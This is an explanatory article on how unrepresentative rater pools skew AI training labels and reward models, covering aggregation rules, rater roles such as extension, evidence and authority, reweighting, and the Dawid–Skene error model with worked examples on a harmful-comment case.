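# Correcting Unrepresentative Rater Pools with Annotator Models, Reweighting and Jury Learning

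## How a rater pool shapes what a model learns

A rater is a person who labels, scores or compares items so that developers can train or test an AI model. Many models learn from such judgments on questions that have no answer key, such as whether a comment is harmful or which of two chatbot replies is better. Raters are usually paid workers or volunteers, and they seldom resemble the people the finished system will affect. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have devised several corrections for this mismatch, which are easier to understand after seeing how separate opinions become a training signal.

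### From ratings to training data

In the simplest case, several raters judge the same item, and the developer combines their answers, usually by majority vote for labels and by averaging for scores. A classifier then learns to predict the combined answer for new items. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that teams often treat the majority answer as a "silver label", a stand-in for a truth that nobody has observed.

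Training a chatbot adds a stage. In the standard sequence described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects human comparisons of its replies, and uses them to train a reward model, which scores outputs. The developer then tunes the language model towards replies with high scores. This method is now the part of a longer training process that deals with style and preference. Most developers who use it still train a single reward model on everyone's preferences combined, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026).

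The way a team combines ratings can remove a minority's view before a reward model is trained. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, in which three to five raters scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores that lay closest together, dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. If five raters gave scores of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, this rule would keep only −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2, a clear win for the first reply. The average of all five is −0.2, which rounds to a tie, and the team left ties out of reward-model training. The reward model would therefore be trained to prefer the first reply, with no input from the two raters who preferred the second just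 as strongly.

Many datasets hold only one rating per comparison, so there is nothing to combine beforehand. *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this typical arrangement by drawing one rating at random from the four available for each comparison. The averaging then takes place inside the reward model. In the usual design, the model gives each reply a score $r$ and treats the probability that a rater prefers the first reply as

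$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

If a share $p$ of raters prefer the first reply, the training error is lowest when the model's predicted probability of that preference equals $p$, which means a score gap of $r_1-r_2=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a change in the mix of raters raises $p$ from 0.40 to 0.60, the gap goes from about −0.41 to +0.41, and the first reply now ranks above the second although neither reply has changed.

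### Two groups and one comment

Suppose a website's operators want a classifier for harmful comments. Their rater pool, all the raters whose judgments enter the dataset, has 1,000 members in two groups, A and B. A group is a set of raters who share a recorded trait or combination of traits, such as age band and country. The target population is the people whose judgments the operators want the classifier to reflect. Ten raters from the pool judge one comment.

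| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the pool | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of the target population | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Raters who judge the comment | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Raters who call it harmful | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The raw share of "harmful" answers is 4/10, or 0.40, so the majority verdict is "not harmful". A classifier trained on majority verdicts gets the same label for this comment as for one that no rater called harmful.

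Hiring more raters through the same channel would not help, because the ten raters already have the same 80:20 split as the pool. If every A rater had a one-in-four chance of calling the comment harmful and every B rater called it harmful, the full pool of 1,000 would return about 200 harmful verdicts from each group, which is a share of 0.40 again. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not change the share. The developer can change it by weighting the judgments, which means multiplying each rater's or group's judgment by a number before combining them. Giving group B its half of the total weight would raise the share above 0.5 and reverse the verdict, but half of the verdict would then depend on the two B raters among the ten.

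Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated how a similar skew affects a classifier. Half of their artificial population was more likely to call a tweet offensive than the other half. They trained the same classifier on two sets of ratings. For each tweet, one set had six raters from each half, and the other had nine from the less likely half and three from the more likely half. Training on the skewed set worsened the classifier's calibration, meaning that the probabilities it assigned were further from the share of people who call the tweet offensive. This effect was larger when the two halves differed more. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no labels, barely changed, so a team that checks only accuracy could miss the skew. The calibration result was clear for offensive language but unstable for hate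 speech, which was much rarer in the data.

### Why raters disagree

Whether the two B raters deserve extra weight depends on why they differ from the six A raters who saw no harm.

The raters may have been careless. Tired or hurried raters make mistakes, and some raters choose answers to maximise their pay. Careless raters tend to contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Showing a rater the same item twice would expose much of this inconsistency, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues quote a count of 56 papers that report such a check, in an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics.

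Raters may also lack the skill a task requires. An attentive rater may not know enough medicine to judge a medical answer, or enough of a dialect to recognise a joke. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, which Xu and Jurgens also cite, untrained raters did no better than chance at telling text by the language model GPT-3 from human writing.

Careless and unskilled raters make mistakes that they would probably avoid with more attention or training. Error correction suits such cases. An analyst can estimate how often each rater is wrong and discount that rater's answers accordingly.

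Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Two raters can read a comment with equal care and understand it equally well, yet only one calls it harmful because the other gives more weight to free speech. No further fact about the comment will show that either made a mistake, so the developer has to decide whose view counts and how much.

Some disagreement comes from the instructions or the item rather than the raters. Harvey and colleagues call it ambiguity when the instructions leave the answer open and impossibility when the item contains too little information. If the guidelines don't specify whether swearing counts as harm, the remedy is to rewrite them.

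These causes can look alike in the data. Six of the eight A raters agree with the majority verdict of all ten raters, and neither of the two B raters does. If this pattern repeated, a rule that removes raters who often disagree with the majority would remove group B. *NUTMEG* (2025), which presents a model that estimates separate answers for separate subpopulations, uses simulated raters to show that older error-correcting models can lead an analyst to mistake good raters who systematically disagree for poor ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Harvey and colleagues discuss, found managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. High agreement doesn't prove that ratings are good either, since raters can share a wrong assumption.

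*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known measurement of how raters' values affect their ratings. The researchers recruited 641 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Every participant rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The participants then answered questionnaires on seven attitudes. The researchers used attention checks to guard against carelessness. They asked for each person's own perception and gave no definition of toxicity that a rater could misapply.

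The higher raters scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between raters' average scores. Raters who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm gave higher racism ratings (0.53), and those who more strongly supported the freedom to say offensive things gave lower ones (−0.47). Raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale), and the two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

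A second study had 173 raters judge 571 posts, with six raters per post, which is closer to how developers build real datasets. Raters with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the associations were modest. Conservative raters rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. In the first study, conservatives had rated anti-Black posts as less racist. A pool with more conservatives would therefore flag fewer anti-Black posts and more posts in African American English, and no single adjustment to the classifier's threshold could undo both shifts.

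Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the team calls the comparison a pilot. The link between raters' beliefs and their ratings is much better supported than the claim that Perspective agrees more with raters who score high on racist beliefs.

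Race's weak predictive power is a reason for caution about grouping raters by demographic traits. Datasets that describe their raters tend to record these traits but not beliefs. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks. For raters who were not in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education to the text improved the model's predictions negligibly. Group averages can still differ when individuals vary this much, but a demographic label is a rough proxy for what a person thinks.

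### How a pool becomes skewed

Recruitment platforms do much to determine who becomes a rater. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Bai and colleagues hired raters for Anthropic's 2022 assistant from among US-based Mechanical Turk workers, screened for the "most prolific", and later added people from the freelance site Upwork. Of these raters, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic stated in general terms that it works with several platforms that engage and manage such workers.

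Raters who label more also have more influence than they would if each person counted equally. MultiPref, the dataset behind the *ResponseRank* experiments, has four ratings for each of 10,461 comparisons. These ratings came from 227 people, an average of about 184 per person.

Screening for skill narrows a pool further. *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese reward-model project, employed 29 full-time raters, all with bachelor's degrees. When two of them disagreed, they had to follow the written guidelines rather than their own judgment, and the hardest cases went to the algorithm developers. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students rate its preference data and discarded 15% of the samples because the raters reached no consensus. Rules like these probably reduce error, but they also select for education and whatever opinions go with it.

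Language has the same effect. The NVIDIA raters came from 77 countries, but the instructions asked them to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words. The vendor that supplies the raters may also matter. Wang and colleagues hired raters through two vendors, and the first vendor's raters gave mostly strong preferences while the second's hedged. They suspect a difference in training, though the second vendor's raters also handled different and possibly easier material.

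Pay and self-selection determine who takes the work and who stays. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report a survey on moral choices that paid $12 an hour, a rate that attracts some people but not others. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, and people with that much patience and free time may not be typical.

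Quotas only partly help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the firm recruiting for the Community Alignment dataset could usually invite people in the right proportions, but the people who did the work were a different mix. Older participants needed more support and often finished late or not at all. Education was the hardest trait to balance.

Outsiders often cannot tell how skewed a rater pool is. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 rating tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of tasks, raters' language proficiency for 24% and their training for 19%. They often omitted raters' pay, and also the demographic traits needed to reweight ratings by group.

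### Skew of culture and skew of period

All these routes produce a skew of culture, meaning that at the time of collection the pool over-represents some of the people in the target population and under-represents others. The date of collection adds a skew of period. A pool that matches its population perfectly at collection can stop matching it later, because people's views change while the dataset stays fixed.

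New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority has measured this drift by repeating the same survey question. Its *Language that may offend in broadcasting (2025)* reports that the share of people who found one blasphemous phrase totally unacceptable on air was 64% in 2013, 55% in 2018, 46% in 2021 and 53% in 2025. Researchers weighted the latest survey, of 1,501 adults, to the census by age, gender, region and ethnicity. A majority label for this phrase would therefore have changed between 2018 and 2021 and changed back by 2025. No one could have safely extrapolated the trend, because attitudes had softened over a long period since 1999 before partly reversing in the last four years, according to the regulator's summary, *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted*.

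Vocabulary changes over time, as opinions do. *HALTT* (2026), which covers more than a century of hateful terms, cites repeated findings that hate-speech classifiers become much less accurate on text written long before or after their training data. New words could cause this drop even if nobody's views had changed, so the drop is weaker evidence of changing values than the New Zealand series.

Short-term inconsistency can also look like a change of opinion. Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over sessions that spanned up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some had moved to a simpler way of deciding, and others seemed to vary at random. In a survey of 1,500 people, random switches largely cancel out, so they are unlikely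 to explain a move from 46% to 53%. With only ten raters, a couple of switches can change the verdict. If two of the six A raters who passed the comment had answered differently on another day, the share would have been 0.60 and the verdict "harmful".

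## Deciding what the ratings are supposed to represent

The website's operators hold ten judgments of one comment, four of them "harmful". They could look for raters who made mistakes, give group B more weight, or let a panel decide. These corrections can produce different verdicts from the same ten answers. The right one depends on what the operators want from their raters, which the answers don't show. Developers often make this choice by default. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), they tend to treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a single truth, which assumes that some raters are wrong whenever they disagree.

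### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play in training a model. In the first, called extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. The designers may overrule any rater because their view is the standard.

In the second role, raters supply evidence that the designers lack, so ignoring them would be irrational. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community believes, such as whether its members find a word offensive.

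The third role is authority. The raters act as a "mini-legislature" for the wider population, and their verdict gives the designers a reason to follow it even if they think it is mistaken.

The table sets out what follows for a project's design, with questions adapted to the website's comment.

| What raters contribute | Whom to recruit | Example question | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine answers |
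|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Does this comment break the site's policy?" | Yes, and so is a match with the designers' own answers | Majority label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Given what you know, is the claim in this comment false?" | Yes | Usually majority label |
| Evidence about a community's beliefs | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | "Would most members find this comment offensive?" | No | Share who give each answer |
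| A binding decision | A random or representative sample | "Should the site remove this comment?" | No | A rule that is fair to the people it affects |

Recruiting diverse raters does not always mean aiming for a representative sample. Coyne argues that when raters judge facts about harm, a wide range of raters matters more than proportional numbers, because outsiders may not foresee how something would hurt a particular group. A group that makes up 1% of the population may need to make up far more than 1% of the raters.

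A small change in wording can turn one kind of question into another. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets in apartments and online comments, and collected 2,000 items for each rule. Twenty people judged whether an item broke the rule, and 20 others said only whether it had the features that the rule prohibits, such as obscene language. Logically, the two methods should find the same violations. The feature questions produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Classifiers trained on the feature answers also raised more false alarms in all four settings. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

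### When agreement is a sign of quality

Agreement between raters is a sign of quality only if there is one answer for them to agree on. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 among raters who said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines, and 0.15 among those who had only a short definition of hate speech.

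The guidelines gave 20 people one belief to apply, whether or not it was a good one. A kappa of 0.78 is therefore a success if the raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment. In a survey of beliefs, it could mean that the instructions suppressed the opinions the researchers wanted to collect.

Agreement can also mislead when raters report on other people's views. In its *General Guidelines* (2025), Google tells people who rate search results to set aside their personal opinions and "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale". For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) had US Democrats, Republicans and Independents rate comments on cable-news videos, both for themselves and as they thought people of the other affiliations would. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most about what Republicans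 would find offensive, but neither group predicted the Republicans' own answers well. A pool without Republicans would therefore have looked reliable on this question even though its predictions were inaccurate.

For beliefs and decisions, a better check is whether each rater gives the same answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers should check this before combining answers, because people often respond without holding an opinion. In its experiments on two preference datasets, dropping highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so a rule for dropping raters also changes whose views the data represent. Even consistent raters may be answering different questions, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always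 takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

The role also determines how to combine the answers. For facts, Condorcet's jury theorem supports a majority vote. If each of 21 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 83% of the time, and adding more raters would raise that figure. For a community's beliefs, the majority label discards the share of people who hold each view, which is what the ratings are supposed to measure.

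A rule for making binding decisions has to be fair to those who lose. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point. This rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. Group B would have few such chances if it regularly disagreed with group A in a pool where A has four-fifths of the votes.

### Projects that mix the roles

Coyne finds that well-known projects gave raters conflicting roles. The team behind InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, wrote that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. It used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off for hiring raters, which fits the extension role. But it also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that is sensitive for different groups, which suggests it wanted knowledge that the researchers lacked. Anthropic's 2022 team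 let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. But it also discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which mixed the team's judgments with the raters' own.

These are minor conflicts, as Coyne acknowledges, and the Slack channel may have been a practical necessity. The InstructGPT case may not be a conflict at all, because Coyne allows that designers can want their system to follow a community's standards. Raters who know those standards would then also be extending the designers' judgment.

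Some of the InstructGPT instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. If raters guess differently about whose standards to apply, the dataset mixes answers to different questions, and weighting the raters afterwards won't separate those answers.

A company can also misdescribe its raters' role by presenting decisions it steered as those of independent raters. It then keeps control of the decisions while appearing to give up responsibility for them.

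Some combinations make sense. People can accept a court jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random from the public. Extension and authority cannot be combined, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires.

Coyne proposes splitting a rating task into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role in each. He would treat a medication dose as a question of fact and offensiveness as a question of community belief. Designers would mainly decide tone, and raters with authority would decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy.

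The website's operators could likewise replace "harmful" with three questions: whether the comment makes a false claim, whether members find it offensive, and whether the site should remove it. They should ask the third question directly, because calculating its answer from the other two would resemble the procedure that flagged too many violations in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments.

Separate dimensions cost more to collect and train on, and they can conflict. A comment may be both true and offensive, and someone has to decide which matters more. Coyne answers that any single score already contains such a weighting, so every method faces this problem. Developers can then ask whether the weighting should come from the designers, evidence or people with authority.

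### Can a company's raters hold authority?

Coyne argues that organisations can create bodies with power over them, as governments do with independent agencies. This is his reply to the objection that raters have no real authority because the company sets up the process and they answer to it. The company would choose the questions and the rule for combining answers, and then not interfere. Coyne adds that the raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the company must consent to be bound.

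This reply shows that raters could have authority, but two prominent consultations did not meet the second condition. *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that in 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans about making AI safe. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot replies. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and drafted changes where the two differed. After internal review it adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". In both exercises the company treated the public's input as evidence and made the decisions itself. Raters have authority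 only if the company has committed in advance to carrying out their verdicts even when it dislikes them.

### Matching the correction to the role

Error models estimate how often each rater is wrong, so they suit questions of fact, where each item has a true answer to infer. They can also be used to extend the designers' judgment, which then takes the place of the true answer. Weighting suits questions about a community's beliefs, where the aim is to estimate the share of people who hold a view.

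In machine learning, a jury is a panel with a chosen composition, and a model predicts its members' judgments. It suits cases in which raters are meant to decide. Gordon and colleagues introduced this method in 2022, and Coyne classes their work under authority. But the practitioner still picks the composition, so the method alone does not give the jury authority over the practitioner.

Skin-cancer images are a clear case for error correction. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* compares biopsy results for 804 images with the judgments of about 21 dermatologists per image. The majority called 141 of 402 melanomas harmless and 136 of 402 harmless moles malignant, so it was right 66% of the time. The dermatologists probably shared many of their mistakes, because independent errors would largely have cancelled out in panels of this size. A panel more representative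 of the world's dermatologists would not solve the problem, since whether a mole is cancerous does not depend on anyone's opinion. The developer should train on the biopsy results or, if there are too few, use them to estimate how often each dermatologist is wrong.

Testing a classifier against the same dermatologists would have hidden the problem, because a classifier trained and tested on their majority labels was about as accurate (75%) as one trained and tested on biopsy labels (74%). The type of label also mattered in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (2021), where models trained on radiologists' labels performed worse than models trained on pathology labels.

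Even a biopsy result depends on someone's reading of a slide. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025) examined disagreement between such readings by having eight outside experts classify the same 800 lesions. An error model remains appropriate here because pathologists who disagree about a lesion are still trying to identify the same disease.

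The website has no equivalent of a biopsy to check the comment's ratings against. If the operators want to know what their members believe, weighting is the right correction, because the two B raters are the only evidence about half of the target population. If the operators want to enforce a written policy, the groups' population shares are irrelevant, and someone who knows the policy can identify the mistakes. If they want members to decide what stays on the site, they need a panel and a voting rule whose results they will abide by.

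### What to write down before collecting ratings

The choice of role can reverse the verdict, so the operators should record that choice before they see any ratings. Otherwise they could choose whichever target produces the verdict they prefer.

The record should begin with the exact question and what the answers represent. Balagopalan and colleagues urge dataset producers to disclose their labelling prompts for this reason. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (2026), a study of AI diagnosis of eye tumours, is a good model. It treats agreement with tissue results and agreement with specialists as "conceptually distinct outcomes", so a reader knows what each score measures.

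The record should next specify the target population, which need not be the general public. Röttger and colleagues cite a project by Arora and colleagues in which women journalists rated harassment aimed at them. The record should also include a date, because a population's majority view can change within a few years, as it did on the blasphemous phrase in New Zealand. It should name whoever approved these choices, so that people who object know whom to challenge.

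The website's full statement could read: "We are estimating the share of our adult members, half of them in group A and half in group B, who in January 2027 would answer yes to 'Do you find this comment harmful?' The head of moderation approved this target on 10 December 2026."

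## Estimating each rater's errors with the Dawid–Skene model

Patient records contain mistakes, and often nobody knows the patient's true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Many later methods for combining ratings from people of unequal reliability build on this method.

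The Dawid–Skene calculation is the same whether or not a question has a true answer. The website's operators could run it on their ratings of harmful comments and get a high probability for one label, even though whether a comment is harmful is a matter of values.

### The model

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one hidden true label. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label for each possible true label. Suppose a cautious rater calls 95% of harmful comments harmful, but also 30% of harmless ones. A "harmful" label from this rater multiplies the odds that a comment is harmful by 0.95/0.30, or about 3. A "not harmful" label divides those odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14, because this rater rarely misses a harmful comment.

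The model also assumes that raters err independently. Once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer carries no further information about another's. Under these assumptions, the probability of all the observed ratings (the likelihood) is

$$L=\prod_{i}\sum_{k}\pi_k\prod_{j\in R_i}\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,r_{ij}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the set of raters who judged item $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer for that item. The parameter $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $\ell$ when the true label is $k$. The product over raters is the probability of an item's ratings if its true label is $k$. The sum covers every possible true label because the true one is unknown.

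An analyst who knew the true labels could count each rater's errors, and one who knew the error rates could infer the labels. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between the two calculations:

1. Start with a guess at each item's label, usually the majority vote. Write $q_{ik}$ for the current probability that item $i$ has true label $k$.
2. In the maximization step, estimate the error rates as if those probabilities were correct. The estimate of $\theta^{(j)}_{k\ell}$ is the sum of $q_{ik}$ over the items that rater $j$ labelled $\ell$, divided by the sum of $q_{ik}$ over all the items that rater $j$ judged. The estimate of $\pi_k$ is the average of $q_{ik}$ over all items.
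3. In the expectation step, use the new error rates to recalculate each item's probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$q_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_{j\in R_i}\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,r_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m\prod_{j\in R_i}\theta^{(j)}_{m,\,r_{ij}}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

EM can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best overall, so the starting guess matters, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024). It is therefore less certain to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates than Dawid and Skene suggested when they called it "slow but sure". Starting from the majority vote gives the pool's largest group an advantage.

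### How accuracy becomes a weight

A common simplification gives each rater a single accuracy $p_j$, the same for harmful and harmless comments. A "harmful" answer then multiplies the odds by $p_j/(1-p_j)$, and a "not harmful" answer divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{not harmful})}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_j s_j\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},$$

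where $\pi$ is the share of comments that are harmful and $s_j$ is +1 if rater $j$ says "harmful" and −1 otherwise. This is a weighted vote. A rater who is right 50% of the time has a weight of 0, and the weight rises to 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%.

The weight is negative when a rater's estimated accuracy is below 50%. At an accuracy of 30%, the weight is −0.85, so the model treats a "harmful" label from that rater as evidence that the comment is harmless.

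### One round on the website's comment

Suppose the ten raters have judged 100 comments. Each A rater matches the majority label on 90 of them and each B rater on 70. The maximization step takes these rates as accuracies, which gives A raters a weight of ln 9 and B raters a weight of ln(7/3). On the comment from the earlier sections, six A raters said "not harmful" and two said "harmful", a net of four votes against. Both B raters said "harmful". With even prior odds, the expectation step gives

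$$-4\ln 9+2\ln\tfrac{7}{3}\approx -8.79+1.69\approx -7.09,$$

which is a probability of about 0.0008 that the comment is harmful, against a raw share of 0.40.

The share measures how the raters split, while 0.0008 is the probability that a single hidden label is "harmful". A classifier trained on 0.0008 would learn almost nothing about the disagreement, just as it would if trained on the majority label.

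The model has also increased Group A's overrepresentation. Group A is half of the target population and 80% of the pool, and it now holds 91% of the total weight. However, much of the certainty comes from assuming that raters err independently. Even if every rater had the pool's average accuracy of 86%, the probability would be only about 0.03.

Further rounds can reinforce the effect. Suppose the raters split five to five on another comment, with both B raters on the "harmful" side. The starting probability that the comment is harmful is 0.5, so the first maximization step counts each B rater as half right. The new weights lower that probability to 0.06, so the next maximization step counts the B raters as almost entirely wrong. Their estimated accuracy and weight then fall.

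This result does not depend on which group is right. If the pool had eight B raters voting "harmful" and two A raters voting "not harmful", with the accuracies reversed, the log-odds would be about +15.9. The model would then treat B's view as the truth and estimate that A raters were error-prone.

### What later models add

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds item difficulty. The chance that rater $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_j$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness. On a very hard item everyone's chance is close to 50%, so a wrong answer barely lowers a rater's estimated ability. This would help keep group B from being underrated because of comments that divide everybody, but not because of comments that A raters find easy.

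MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation; Hovy and colleagues, 2013) adds a spamming component. As *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) explains, a rater gives the correct label on each item with a probability called competence. Otherwise the rater is spamming and answers according to a personal habit, such as always clicking "no". The model does not allow for a rater who pays attention and reaches a different view.

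Other variants deal with scarce data. On a five-point scale, each rater's confusion matrix has 20 free parameters. Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, studied 148 trained judges who gave 6,008 ratings of the relevance of 48 search results. The Dawid–Skene model needs 2,964 parameters for this dataset, about one for every two ratings, and its accuracy fell faster than that of the other models when there were fewer ratings per item. A single matrix shared by all the judges was too rigid. Liu and Wang got better results with a prior that pulls each judge's matrix towards a common pattern in which correct answers are the most likely.

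Venanzi and colleagues instead assumed that raters fall into clusters with similar confusion matrices. Such a model could give group B its own matrix, but it would still measure B against one true label. Joint training, which fits a classifier and the raters' confusion matrices together using the items' content and the raw ratings, also measures raters against one true label. The content lets the system draw on similar items when an item has few ratings.

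These models can work well where true answers exist. Ibrahim and colleagues' 2024 review compares methods on three Mechanical Turk datasets. Compared with majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model with EM lowered the error rate from 21.3% to 12.0% on one dataset, 34.9% to 30.0% on another and 10.3% to 7.3% on the third.

In *Truth Inference at Scale*, Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019) found that most existing models were less accurate than a simple majority vote on ten real datasets. They argue that earlier papers had favoured settings with three or fewer ratings per item, or with many bad raters. In practice, teams often collect five or more ratings from people they have already screened, which leaves less error to correct.

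### When the ratings can reveal the error rates

It may seem impossible to grade raters without an answer key, but agreement between them contains the necessary information. Let $c_{12}$ be the share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. If each has a single accuracy and they err independently, then $c_{12}=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$. Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. A third rater brings the total to three equations and three unknowns, so that

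$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the agreement figures are $c_{12}=0.48$, $c_{13}=0.32$ and $c_{23}=0.24$. The formula gives $(2p_1-1)^2=0.64$, so $p_1$ is either 0.9 or 0.1.

The two solutions fit the ratings equally well. Either all three raters are mostly right, or they are all mostly wrong and every true label is the opposite. Analysts normally choose the solution in which most raters do better than chance. For questions about values, this choice amounts to assuming that the majority is right.

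A similar result holds for full confusion matrices. The model is identifiable, up to a relabelling of the classes, if three raters judge enough of the same items and their answers carry sufficient information about every class (reviewed in Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024). Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) show in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that data on pairs of raters can be enough. For each label, their simplest method needs at least one rater who almost never gives that label to an item of another class. They recommend assigning work so that every pair of raters has some items in common.

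These results assume the model is true. The formula for $p_1$ gives an accuracy whenever the agreement figures allow one, even if the items have no true labels.

### How shared values break independence

Suppose raters 1 and 2 belong to group A, rater 3 belongs to group B, and all three match some real standard 70% of the time. If they erred independently, any two of them would agree on 58% of items. But the A raters share an outlook and often make the same errors, so they agree with each other on 90%. The formula then gives each A rater an accuracy of 95% and the B rater 59%. The B rater's weight falls to an eighth of an A rater's, although all three are equally accurate.

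Shared deviations of this kind appear in real ratings. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Because the direction of the difference depends on the content, these ratings also violate the assumption that a rater has the same error rates on every item.

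The smaller group may even be more accurate. *Subjective Isms?* (2024) cites a finding by Larimore and colleagues that white raters were far less competent than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism. In a mostly white pool, a Dawid–Skene model could treat the majority's shared mistake as the correct label and estimate higher error rates for the raters who noticed the racism.

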